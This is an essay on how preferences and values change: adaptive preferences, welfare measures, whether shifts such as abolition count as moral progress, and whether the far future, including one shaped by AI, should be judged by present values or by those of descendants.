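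### Von Weizsäcker's way out of the circle

People with the piano owner's tastes value a thing more when they lack it, but most people seem to value it more when they have it. In a standard experiment, a researcher gives mugs to a random half of a class, and the students who receive one ask more money for it than the others will pay. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, turns this tendency into a general condition. If someone whose tastes have adjusted to x prefers y to x, she must still prefer y to x once her tastes have adjusted to y. For example, a person who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after she has moved there and her tastes have adjusted.

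Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "adaptive" and also uses the term "preference conservatism". The second term is less likely to cause confusion, because philosophers usually use "adaptive" for the preferences of people who stop wanting what they cannot have. Fixed preferences also satisfy the condition, as the limiting case in which moving does not change them.

Preference conservatism does not by itself prevent cycles. The valley meets the condition, since people approve of each move both before and after it, and von Weizsäcker gives an abstract example with the same pattern. He rules out cycles by adding three assumptions about choices between bundles of goods that come in any quantity:

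- Continuity: a clear preference survives any small enough change in the bundles or in the person's tastes.
- Non-satiation: a person always prefers more of the goods to less, whatever her tastes.
- Regularity: take all the bundles of two goods that a person likes exactly as much as a given bundle, and draw them as a curve. Curves drawn through the same bundle for two different sets of tastes must either coincide or meet only at that bundle.

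With more than two goods, he must also assume that if a person can get from one bundle to another through an approved intermediate step, some mixture of the first and last bundles can also serve as that step. He proves that under these assumptions no series of approved changes can lead back to its start.

The full proof is long, but he gives a short version for cases in which scores from different tastes lie on a common scale. Let U(y; x) be the score that a person used to x gives to y. He assumes that nobody rates a situation lower when they are used to it than they would with any other tastes. If a person moves from x to y and then to z, and welcomes each move beforehand, then

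U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y) < U(z; y) ≤ U(z; z)

Each "<" holds because she prefers the next situation to her present one, and each "≤" holds because getting used to a situation never makes her like it less. Her score for the situation she is in therefore rises with every move, so she can't return to x, where her score would be back at its starting value. The assumption about getting used to a situation fails in the valley, because farmers rate the market town at 6 and the people who live there rate it at 5.

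The short version of the theorem requires a common scale, which gambles cannot supply. The full theorem doesn't need that scale, but its assumptions fit choices about groceries better than choices about constitutions. Continuity requires intermediate options, and some policy choices have none. A country either recognises a marriage or does not, and a valley may have only three possible uses. The theorem is therefore most useful where a policy can change by degrees.

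Von Weizsäcker also proves a converse. He assumes that a person who faces the same prices and income for long enough ends up buying the same things whatever tastes she began with. If a series of approved changes never leads back to its starting point, we can then assign each bundle a number V that does not depend on current tastes. V is higher for y than for x exactly when a series of approved changes leads from x to y. In effect, this ranks outcomes in a fixed way even though preferences change. It can rank two situations even when people in each prefer to stay where they are.

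Suppose each krona of a road charge, up to ten, is worth 1 point to a resident in cleaner and quieter streets. She also dislikes change, and loses 0.2 points times the square of the difference between the new charge and the one she is used to. A jump from no charge to ten kronor is worth 10 − 0.2 × 10² = −10 points, so she votes against it. An increase of one krona is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points, so she accepts it. Once she is used to that charge, she accepts another krona, and after ten increases she pays the charge she would have rejected at the outset. She would reject each one-krona reduction, which is worth −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 points, so ten kronor ranks above zero. If the city had imposed the full charge at once and waited, she would have resented it at first and later refused to give it up, much as Stockholm's residents did.

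Von Weizsäcker needs what he calls the Improvement Axiom to treat the end of such a path as better for her. Under this axiom, people who know their preferences will change along the way still prefer a series of improvements to staying put, provided the series does not lead back to its start. He considers this a weak assumption, and it probably is for food, housing and road charges. But the young Russian socialist would reject it, even if he expected to welcome each step of his drift into conservatism when it came. Residents who accept one more security camera each year might likewise reach a level of surveillance they would now find intolerable. If they would object to that level on principle, their consent to each small step is weak evidence that they are better off.

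Preference conservatism also discourages change. Von Weizsäcker says that voters in Britain, Germany and Switzerland all complain about their health systems, but that large majorities in each country would refuse to switch to either of the others. He cites no survey figures. At most one of the three systems can be the best for everybody, so some voters are probably defending an inferior one. He suspects that a path of acceptable steps from one system to another exists, but that voters would find its early stages too burdensome. Collective decisions make change harder, because existing rules continue until a majority changes them. He thinks markets suffer less from this problem, since an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have voted against and let them change their minds. In Stockholm, a small party with a strong bargaining position filled the entrepreneur's role.

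### People who stop wanting what they cannot have

The tendency that protects the valley's people from going in circles can also make a bad situation look acceptable. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the story to ask why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants when those wants may have shrunk to fit what it allows. Suppose a government closes secondary schools to girls. At first many of them resent it, but ten years later most say they never cared for study. A survey would find little unmet demand. Elster distinguishes the fox from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, because the fox doesn't notice that his mind has changed.

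Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Men earned more than she did and could advance to easier, better-paid work that was closed to women. She did not protest, and seems to have regarded the arrangement as the way things were. If preference satisfaction is the standard, her acceptance makes the injustice count for less. Nussbaum thinks this is a reason to judge societies partly by a list of central capabilities, things people should be able to do or be whether or not they currently ask for them. The list includes bodily health, education and some control over one's surroundings.

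Under this approach, officials may start to treat poor women's opinions as symptoms. Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, warns that outsiders often mistake a reasonable bargain for a distorted value. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may believe that she deserves less food, or she may be protecting a marriage on which her safety and income depend. In the second case, she needs better options, not better preferences. Even people who have adapted to deprivation in one part of life usually have clear and demanding views about others. Khader would still count a preference as suspect if it conflicts with someone's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. But she thinks this suspicion is a reason to talk with the person about what she wants, not permission to decide for her.

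Von Weizsäcker's before-and-after test gives the right answer about the government's closure of the schools, because the girls objected at the time and later contentment cannot make up for that. But the test also rejects the Stockholm charge, which people also opposed beforehand and supported later. Since approval rose after both policies, the pattern of approval cannot explain why one seems acceptable and the other does not. We have to look at what each policy did to people's lives, or at how their opinions changed. We cannot apply the test to Jayamma's case, because she grew up under the arrangement and had no earlier preferences to consult.

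### Ranking situations together with the values people have in them

One response is to count people's preferences about their own values as well as about their circumstances. The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed that a state could compare its citizens' welfare, without favouring any view of the good life, by measuring how far each person satisfies her idealised preferences about her own life. Voorhoeve argues that this standard has to include preferences about one's own values, which he calls extended preferences.

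Limited preferences rank situations while the person's values stay the same, whereas extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and a set of values. Suppose two food lovers enjoy every dish equally, but one is happy as he is and the other would gladly trade his love of fine dining for a love of music. They have the same limited preferences about dinner but different preferences about what kind of person to be. Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences are central to most lives. For example, someone committed to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it, and a good friend acts to preserve a friendship that is starting to fade.

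Extended preferences seem to deal with sour grapes, but they can change as well. A girl could say that she would rather be a frustrated person who values education than a contented one who does not. A welfare measure based on that preference would record that closing the schools and changing her mind had harmed her. But after ten years she may be glad that she no longer has such ambitions.

Voorhoeve illustrates the problem with Paul, a struggling artist who rates a banker's life well below his own but would rate it higher if he became a banker. If the state measures his welfare at each time by the extended preferences he then has, it will record a rise from 0.8 to 1 if he becomes a banker. It will therefore consider a place at business school more valuable to him than support for his art, although he dreads losing his artistic values. Measuring his welfare by the preferences he has today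 avoids this result. But once Paul is a happy banker, the state will still be using values he has given up, and will count an opportunity to turn him back into a struggling artist as a benefit.

Weighting Paul's earlier and later selves, as Pettigrew does, would only combine the two faults. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set of values by how long a person holds it. If Paul spends thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, this method implies that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his welfare, even though he now sees no point in them.

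Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard should instead use a list of goods that people with many different values can recognise as important. His case for a list starts from free and well-informed changes of mind, whereas Nussbaum's starts from deprivation. Critics usually object that a common list overrides people's own views of their welfare. Voorhoeve replies that preference measures do this too, since any such measure must override the views of either Paul the artist or Paul the banker. He adds that the list should include whatever enables people to keep or develop the values they want to have. That item would count against indoctrination and school closures, but not against Stockholm's charge, which left residents as able as before to decide what they cared about. The goods on the list still need weights, and people who disagree about how to live will also disagree about the weights.

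### Whether the law can leave preferences alone

All these proposals give the state some reason to look beyond what citizens say they want, which many liberals think it should not do. Sunstein (1991), in *Preferences and Politics*, replies that a government cannot simply take preferences as given, because its laws have already helped to form them. Either a factory has a legal right to pollute or its neighbours have a legal right to clean air, and, as in the mug experiment, people tend to value a right more highly once it belongs to them. If officials ask the neighbours how much clean air is worth to them, their answer will partly depend on who already holds the right. Officials cannot find out what people would have wanted without any law, because without law nobody would own anything to bargain with.

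Sunstein describes three situations in which a democracy may reasonably act against the preferences people show as consumers. Citizens may have aspirations that their private choices do not express, as when people who mostly watch light entertainment vote to fund serious broadcasting. They may have lowered their hopes because of unjust conditions, as the girls did when their schools closed. Or they may be caught in a habit such as smoking, where each cigarette makes the next harder to resist and the habit as a whole leaves them worse off by their own standards. In the broadcasting case, the state acts on a preference that citizens have endorsed by voting. When people have lowered their hopes, the state must decide which opinions to discount, so much more depends on official judgement.

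Von Weizsäcker makes a strong version of the liberal objection, even though he agrees that preferences depend on society. A ballot counts whatever caused the voter to mark it as she did, and secrecy protects her from having to justify it. He thinks a free society should place other personal decisions inside a similar "decision box", using privacy, property rights and due process. Since every preference has causes, officials who may disregard a choice because of where it came from can always find grounds to disregard one they dislike. A government that may also shape preferences is further tempted to make its policies popular by changing what the people who judge them want.

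The usual reply is that no policy is neutral. Free roads encourage people to buy cars, live far from work and think they should not be charged to drive on them. Stockholm's politicians would have influenced what residents later wanted whether or not they kept the roads free. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the state can leave preferences untouched by doing nothing, but it does not show that all influence is equally acceptable. East Germans may have become attached to the state because they got used to a public sector or because schools taught them the virtues of communism. Any lasting system, including a market economy, gets people used to it as a side effect. The teaching was an attempt to secure children's approval, and a government can refrain from that.

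Stockholm's charge was a side-effect case, and the city held a free vote on it in which opponents could campaign. Opponents had asked for a referendum because they were confident of winning, but politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial, a decision Eliasson considers crucial. A vote in 2005 would probably have ended the scheme before it began. Either date would have been democratic, but choosing the date also meant choosing whether to count residents' preferences from before or after the trial.

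## When is a change of values moral progress?

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships as a young man. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about the work. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how he looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Almost everybody now thinks his later view was better. But approval also rose after Stockholm's road charge and after the imagined closure of the girls' schools, so people who call the end of slavery moral progress need grounds other than later approval.

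### Why approval from the end point is weak evidence

In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with Patel, the philosopher William MacAskill says that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that had left a world without Jews. Their approval would be as sincere as anyone's approval of the abolition of slavery. This is the self-approval problem. Whichever way values change, people judge the past by their new values, and by those values it looks mistaken.

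An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks values are equally likely to have improved or worsened over three centuries, and that people would be 95 per cent likely to approve of the result either way. Learning that they do approve leaves the odds even, at 0.5 × 0.95 to 0.5 × 0.95.

Values that change at random can give a convincing illusion of progress. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that anyone who measures progress by closeness to their own values will see it even if those values got there by chance. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines a culture with 26 values, each between −1 and +1. One culture might put racial equality at +0.8, and another at −0.3 because its members think people ought to favour their own race.

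Suppose each of the 26 values rises or falls by 0.1 every century, with equal chances, and none reaches its limit. The steps are independent, so the expected squared change in one value after k centuries is 0.1² × k. If we add this up over all 26 values and take the square root, the typical distance between a society's values now and k centuries ago is

d(k) = √(26 × 0.1² × k) ≈ 0.51 × √k

| Period | Typical distance from today's values |
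|---|---|
| 16 centuries ago | 2.04 |
| 9 centuries ago | 1.53 |
| 4 centuries ago | 1.02 |
| 1 century ago | 0.51 |
| Today | 0 |
| 4 centuries from now | 1.02 |

People today would look back on sixteen centuries of steady improvement. They would see the same record if every step had gone the other way, because reversing all the steps would leave past values just as far from today's. They would also expect the future to be a decline, though the people living in it would think today's values fell short.

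Real people are less satisfied with themselves than this. Schwitzgebel notes that older generations often complain that the young fall short of some imagined past. Yudkowsky is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, so he can easily imagine his descendants condemning him for how his society treated these animals. Someone with such doubts does not treat their present values as the standard of perfection, but the doubts do not show that earlier changes were improvements. The random walk does not rule out improvement either. It shows only that we need evidence that would look different if values had changed for the worse.

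### A trend that opponents could also measure

Schwitzgebel suggests looking for evidence of moral progress in the long history of many cultures. If the correct score for racial equality is +0.8, societies near that score should tend to stay there, and a society at −0.6 should drift towards it, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. If values change at random, societies should not tend to stay at any particular score, and trends in different cultures should often run in opposite directions. He compares cultures because a trend within one culture could last for centuries through inertia alone. He also accepts François Kammerer's criticism that history might have a direction that is not moral, such as the growing dominance of capitalism.

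Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, thinks history has a moral direction. As a moral realist, he believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and that people can know some of these truths. He points out that Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3, and that every country now outlaws slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. He calls the trend liberal in a broad sense, meaning that it is toward the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion.

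He gives three reasons for thinking that the changes were not a random walk: they fit together as one outlook, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. This is much better evidence than approval because it does not depend on liking the result. An admirer of ancient Sparta could measure the same trend and call it a decline.

Huemer thinks values have changed because people have been discovering moral truths. Societies once disagreed about the age and origin of the Earth and converged as they learned more, and he thinks the same has happened in ethics. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and so have slightly more accurate moral views. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his readers had accepted that, later reformers could argue for extending toleration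 further. Huemer thinks injustice affects events through people's beliefs, rather than directly like a physical force. He argues that slavery is unjust and that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people would probably come to see that it is unjust. Because people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, we could have expected them to abolish slavery.

The conclusion follows easily if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, but critics dispute that they do. Huemer believes it mainly because he thinks nothing else explains such a broad trend, so his case depends on the rival explanations being weak.

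### The same trend without moral truth

Debunking explanations trace moral beliefs to causes that have nothing to do with whether the beliefs are true. The best-known example is Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Nearly all human beings think they have reason to survive and to care for their children, and creatures who thought otherwise would have left few descendants. Street asks realists how this influence of natural selection is related to the moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, selection has shaped our values independently of the truth, and most of them are probably wrong. If they are related, realists have to claim that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler claim that certain attitudes helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

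Street's argument is about the oldest parts of our values, and she allows that culture and rational reflection have shaped the rest. Her argument does not explain why values became more liberal. Huemer adds that genes change far too slowly to explain shifts such as the end of American segregation laws in the 1960s. He welcomes evolutionary explanations of tribal loyalty and the love of conquest, because they give us a reason to distrust the values that liberalism replaced.

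Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, tries to explain moral progress through two processes that don't depend on moral truths. The first is driven by self-interest. Most people in a harsh hierarchy dislike being abused and resist when they get the chance. Cofnas thinks hunter-gatherers once overthrew their dominant males for this reason, and that farming later let rulers with armies dominate again, so the modern trend away from hierarchy is partly a return to an earlier state. The second is driven by empathy, which people feel more easily as societies grow richer and less violent. Cofnas thinks empathy exists because it helped our ancestors to reproduce.

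Huemer would still find it a remarkable coincidence that so many societies changed their minds about so many things at once. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes were not independent. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality borrowed arguments from each other, the Indian independence movement inspired others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that most of them had been through. Independence greatly affects how surprising the agreement is. If ten societies each had an even chance of rejecting slavery for reasons unrelated to justice, the chance that all ten would reject it is 1 in 1,024 if they decided independently, but 1 in 2 if one decided and the other nine copied it.

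Hopster also thinks that people can reason their way to wider moral concern without discovering any moral truth, because they dislike being inconsistent. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel pressed to find a relevant difference between the two or give up one of her attitudes. As Hopster admits, consistency does not determine which one she gives up, so she could become crueller to dogs. The direction of change has to come from shared experience, such as the memory of Nazi rule.

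These explanations weaken Huemer's argument but do not show that he is wrong. People who suffer an injustice may be the first to recognise it, in which case their self-interest could help them learn the truth. Cofnas himself concludes that convergence supports neither side. One can also believe in progress and reject realism, as Sauer does in *Moral Teleology*.

### Looking at how people changed their minds

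Other philosophers try to identify progress without first settling whether moral truths exist. They ask whether people changed their values through a process that tends to correct mistakes. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that power distorts moral judgement and that abstract argument does little to correct the distortion. For example, American abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule were largely ineffective. A slaveholder could reply that in a slave's place he would want a kind master, and think he already was one.

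Elizabeth Anderson, a pragmatist, thinks people should test moral principles by living by them and seeing what happens. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) examines the labour arrangements that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery. She argues that people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected by such a test helps to design it and interpret the results. Freed people disputed the terms on which they would work, and so helped to decide what "free labour" would mean.

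Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats morality as a social technology that people developed because they often failed to respond to each other's needs. Moral progress then means solving such problems, much as medicine progresses by curing diseases without a picture of perfect health. In later work, Kitcher asks what people would agree on in a discussion that included everyone affected, used the best available information and required participants to take each other's concerns seriously.

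As Cofnas summarises the theory of Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, people restrict their moral concern to their own group when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack, and extend it when life is safer. This suggests that a society that turns against foreigners during an epidemic may have learned nothing about them. But the generosity of comfortable people is also a response to their conditions, so we need another reason to trust it more. One possible reason is that frightened people treat outsiders as dangerous whether or not they are. Cofnas objects that the theory does not explain the change in how men treat women, since fear of infection or attack from women was never why men oppressed them.

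Procedural accounts can distinguish the Stockholm charge from the closed schools. Stockholm's residents could campaign against the charge and vote it down, whereas the girls had no say and lost the education that might have helped them object. But giving everyone a voice is itself a liberal value, and a planter who thought slaves had no right to be heard would have rejected Anderson's test. Her best reply is that planters also made factual claims, for instance that slaves were content or that nobody would work without the whip. Even a planter ought to admit that the people he was describing could show those claims to be false.

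### Abolition as a test case

British antislavery grew rapidly after the late 1780s. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, sermons and images spread the details of plantation life, local societies sent Parliament huge numbers of petitions, and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time. Activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people in the colonies revived it, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

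No country now allows slavery by law, which is hard to explain as chance. If values moved at random, countries should have gone back to slavery about as readily as they gave it up. France did go back once, when it restored slavery in its colonies in 1802 after abolishing it in 1794, and abolished it again in 1848. Nazi Germany later forced millions of people to work in conditions close to slavery.

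On Huemer's account, we would expect different societies to recognise the injustice of slavery independently. But according to the historian Christopher Brown, whose argument 80,000 Hours summarises, people questioned slavery in many civilisations and slaves sometimes rebelled, yet only the British movement grew into lasting and successful moral advocacy against it. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several such movements. A realist can rightly answer that a discovery may happen once and then spread, but a single discovery that others copied is not a striking case of convergence.

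Doubts about slavery were much older than the campaign against it. Hopster cites work by Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists could succeed only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. That helps explain when abolition happened, but a workable alternative does not give anyone a motive to adopt it. Sugar was the most profitable plantation crop, and Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, so Britain did not simply drop a practice that had become unprofitable.

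Cofnas's theory fits the rebellions well, since enslaved people had every reason to want freedom. Self-interest does not explain why British shoppers gave up sugar, so the theory has to explain their boycott by empathy. Anderson's account covers both groups, because the campaign combined resistance by the people affected with evidence that slavery's defenders could not easily ignore. It also fits Brown's claim, in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the political and moral conditions in which British campaigners came together. But one success is limited evidence for a method. Movements with terrible aims have also used pamphlets and boycotts, so the method must include those who stand to lose from the change as well as those who want it.

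The strongest reason to call abolition progress may not require any of these theories. The claim that people accepted slavery before 1780 leaves out the slaves. Some may have objected only to their own enslavement, but they did not need a later century's values to do so. The self-approval problem is therefore much less serious for abolition than for a change in which everyone affected held the old values before and the new ones afterwards.

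### What people would want if they knew more

There may be no dissenters to consult about changes of that second kind. Idealised preferences offer another way to judge them, because people can approve in advance of revisions to their own preferences. A person can say now that a future change in her values would be an improvement if it brought them closer to what she would want after learning the facts and thinking clearly, whether or not her later self was pleased with the change.

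Richard Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A man might want to be a surgeon only because his parents spoke of other work with contempt. If the desire fades as he thinks carefully about a surgeon's working day and a carpenter's, he has no good reason to pursue surgery.

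Peter Railton saw that what a fully informed person wants for herself might be wrong for someone less informed. She would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but her ordinary self might need one. So in *Moral Realism* (1986), he asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Railton thinks this makes clear fluids good for Lonnie, even while he does not want them.

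Judging changes by what people would want if fully informed can condemn changes that everybody welcomes afterwards. If girls whose schools closed later become content, but would still want an education after learning vividly what both kinds of life are like, their contentment does not count as an improvement. But full information need not make anybody kind, since a slaveholder might know in detail how his slaves suffer and still prefer the income. For moral questions, Railton adds a requirement to count the interests of everyone affected equally, which does not follow from information alone.

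David Sobel doubts that the fully informed self is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he considers how someone could learn what all her possible lives would be like. Reports are not enough for what L. A. Paul later called transformative experiences, so she would need to live the lives, presumably one after another. But if she remembers a career in the city, she cannot find out what it is like to spend a whole life in a village and know nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end, she may not be able to make sense of them together, and the shock might leave her unable to judge.

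The order of the lives may also affect the answer. Someone who lives as a monk first may find trading stocks frantic and pointless, while someone who trades first may find the monastery empty. Ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one of them. We could accept only the rankings that come out the same in every order. That would probably imply that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk, but it may not settle the choice between the monastery and the trading floor. Making small revisions that the person approves one at a time wouldn't solve the problem either, because approved steps can lead in a circle, as they did in the valley.

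Connie Rosati objects in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that one informed person may be unable to appreciate very different lives from the inside, because each takes a certain character and those characters may be incompatible. A cautious woman who acquired the traits needed to enjoy war reporting might no longer be someone whose advice her cautious self would trust. Railton's advisor at least advises the ordinary woman instead of choosing for herself. But Sobel suspects that an advisor with so much experience might view her ordinary self as people view the prospect of severe brain damage, and think that self would be better off dead.

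These objections are much weaker against modest idealisation. A person can learn a few relevant facts, hear from people who have lived differently and think again without becoming someone very different. This often helps with a particular decision, but it cannot provide a complete ranking of futures whose inhabitants have very different characters, which is where people most need one.

### Working towards values one does not yet have

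Full information is also an odd requirement for ordinary moral learning, since people usually begin to change before they know what they are changing into. Agnes Callard describes this process in *Aspiration* (2018) with the example of a student who is bored by symphonies but takes a course in classical music because she suspects that she is missing something. She cannot be acting on a love of music that she does not yet have. If she only wanted a good grade, she would have no reason to listen more carefully than the exam requires.

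Callard says that such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which anticipate a value they only partly understand. The grade, or chocolate for sitting through a whole symphony, may keep the student listening for an evening. But she knows these are poor reasons to listen, and she hopes to replace them with better ones. Unlike an ambitious person who wants money or fame and already has a good idea of why, she expects that her idea of what she wants will change as she gets closer to it.

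An aspirant thinks her present values are deficient and treats the self she hopes to become as a standard for her present efforts. Pettigrew instead weighs present and future selves against each other. Callard thinks some people become parents through aspiration. They spend time with other people's children and try to imagine caring for their own, so their values have already begun to change by the time the child arrives.

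So people's present indifference to a future they cannot yet appreciate is not a decisive objection to it. The student's boredom does not show that music is worthless, and Newton's easy conscience did not show that his trade was harmless. But the later self's approval is not decisive either, because a recruit to a cult may also feel that something is missing, do exercises he does not understand and end up grateful. Callard regards aspiration as a kind of learning, so there must be something of value to learn. Philosophers who deny that values are independent of attitudes will have to explain such learning in another way. One practical difference is that the student can play the recordings to friends who dislike them, listen to their reasons and drop the course, whereas a cult usually tries to stop its recruits from doing anything similar.

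Aspiration also requires the person to help bring about the change in her own values. Value drift, which nobody chose, does not qualify even if people are content with the result, and neither does a change that a government brings about in people who never sought it. A woman who joined the sugar boycott in the 1790s did not need to picture a society of racial equality or know whether she would feel at home in one. She only needed to feel uneasy about the sugar in her tea and let what she heard about the plantations correct her. Her neighbour, who saw nothing wrong with her own values, had no such reason to work towards that society, although her great-grandchildren might be ashamed of her.

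## Should the long-term future be judged by our values or by our descendants'?

The woman who gave up sugar in the 1790s probably shared many values with her great-grandchildren, but we cannot expect to share as many with people living ten thousand years from now. They may disagree with us about family, freedom, religion and which creatures matter, and the people whose decisions shaped their world will be long dead.

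Some people who write about the far future think that a world that abandons our values would be a loss, because our values are the only standard we have for judging it. Others reply that every generation has departed from its ancestors' values, so there is no special reason to treat ours as final. A third group would protect people's ability to keep reflecting on values, whatever they conclude. Much of the debate comes from people who study advanced AI, because they think it could either speed up changes in values or stop them.

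### Accepting a loss because it seems inevitable

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, argues that people with different values will shape the future to suit themselves, making it worse by our values than it could have been. He is concerned about value drift, a change in values that no one chose and that need not be an improvement. He thinks a slow change is as bad as a sudden one if both have the same result, though the slow one feels more normal. He calls willingness to accept this loss "value deathism", comparing it to the mistake of people who persuade themselves that death is good because they cannot escape it.

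Most people care about what happens after they die, even though they will not be there to mind. Few would take a yearly payment on condition that their families would suffer as soon as they themselves died. Ideals, unlike most tastes, also apply after we die. Someone who thinks torture is wrong wants people not to torture each other in ten thousand years, even if those people see nothing wrong with it.

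Nesov's view allows for correcting mistakes. Many of our ancestors condemned lending money at interest, and some might have changed their minds if they had seen how a modern economy uses loans. Those who objected because they thought loans ruined the poor could have welcomed harmless loans without giving up anything they cared about.

However, anyone who has values can use this argument. A medieval inquisitor could use it to justify regretting religious toleration, and by his standard he would be right. Nesov can accept this, since the inquisitor's regret gives us no reason to bring back the Inquisition. But the argument shows only that people who hold ideals for the whole future should mind if their descendants abandon those ideals, not that our values are better than our descendants'.

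### Descendants who were never going to agree with us

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks our descendants would not share our values with or without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, two years would bring as much change as a century does now. Hanson adds that people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance. If those changes were progress on the whole, they happened partly because our ancestors did not foresee them.

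In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which a speaker called Katja suggests that people's methods change a lot while their core values, such as experiencing happiness, change little. Hanson replies that people in ancient times cared much less about happiness than we do. If Katja is right, Nesov has less to fear from human descendants, because biology limits how far their values can drift.

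Hanson extends his view to machines in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he argues that future AIs will be our descendants, not rival aliens, so fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. This is a weak reason to accept their values, since natural selection can favour things we have no reason to want. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson himself predicts that our descendants will probably come to value simply having more descendants, which he finds one of the most disturbing predictions he knows.

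Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random. Nobody living ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. People who fear that AI will make humanity "lose control of its future" may therefore fear losing control that humanity never had.

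Garfinkel suggests several clearer worries. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control. All of these could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its users intended, so fear of value change is not specific to AI. He still considers AI a natural focus for people who fear very different and bad values, because human biology pushes people towards some values and AI systems need not have the same biases.

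Garfinkel also doubts that changes in values have been the main cause of social change. He guesses that without new technology and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. For example, people did not come to approve of hierarchy and then take up farming as a result. A commenter on his post offers a counterexample: vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel accepts that such differences matter, though he thinks technology matters more over very long periods. If he is right, people who want to preserve their values may also have to control the technologies that would change those values.

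### Whether the Greeks should have stopped us

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not stop later generations from becoming different from them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, examines this argument in his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He thinks our gladness is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad that they came to exist instead of people with other values. If we accidentally created descendants who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we had not interfered. This is the self-approval problem again, except that here descendants approve of the past that produced them.

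Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more Greek. On one traditional view they would, because Aristotle could come to see why slavery is wrong, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

But Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. That suggests the Greeks would be horrified by us even after careful reflection, and Hanson wants us to interfere as little as they did. Carlsmith replies that this would likely produce a future that would horrify us on reflection too. If Hanson is right about how values changed, people who care about the future have a reason to control it more. Carlsmith doubts that the Greeks would be so horrified, but he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what later people will value.

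Hanson's position makes more sense as an appeal to fairness between generations. We would have resented the ancient Greeks having a veto over our values, so we should not claim one over our descendants' values. But people who find this persuasive already value fairness and tolerance, and they still have to decide what to do if their descendants seem likely to abandon both.

Hanson has since developed a separate worry about value change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he explains that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most living close to subsistence. Those that adopted harmful customs tended to lose out through famine, disease or invasion. Today's few large, rich cultures rarely collapse, so little corrects them when their values change. He compares them to companies, whose cultures usually decay even though managers have the power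 and the money to prevent it. Industries improve mainly because better companies replace worse ones.

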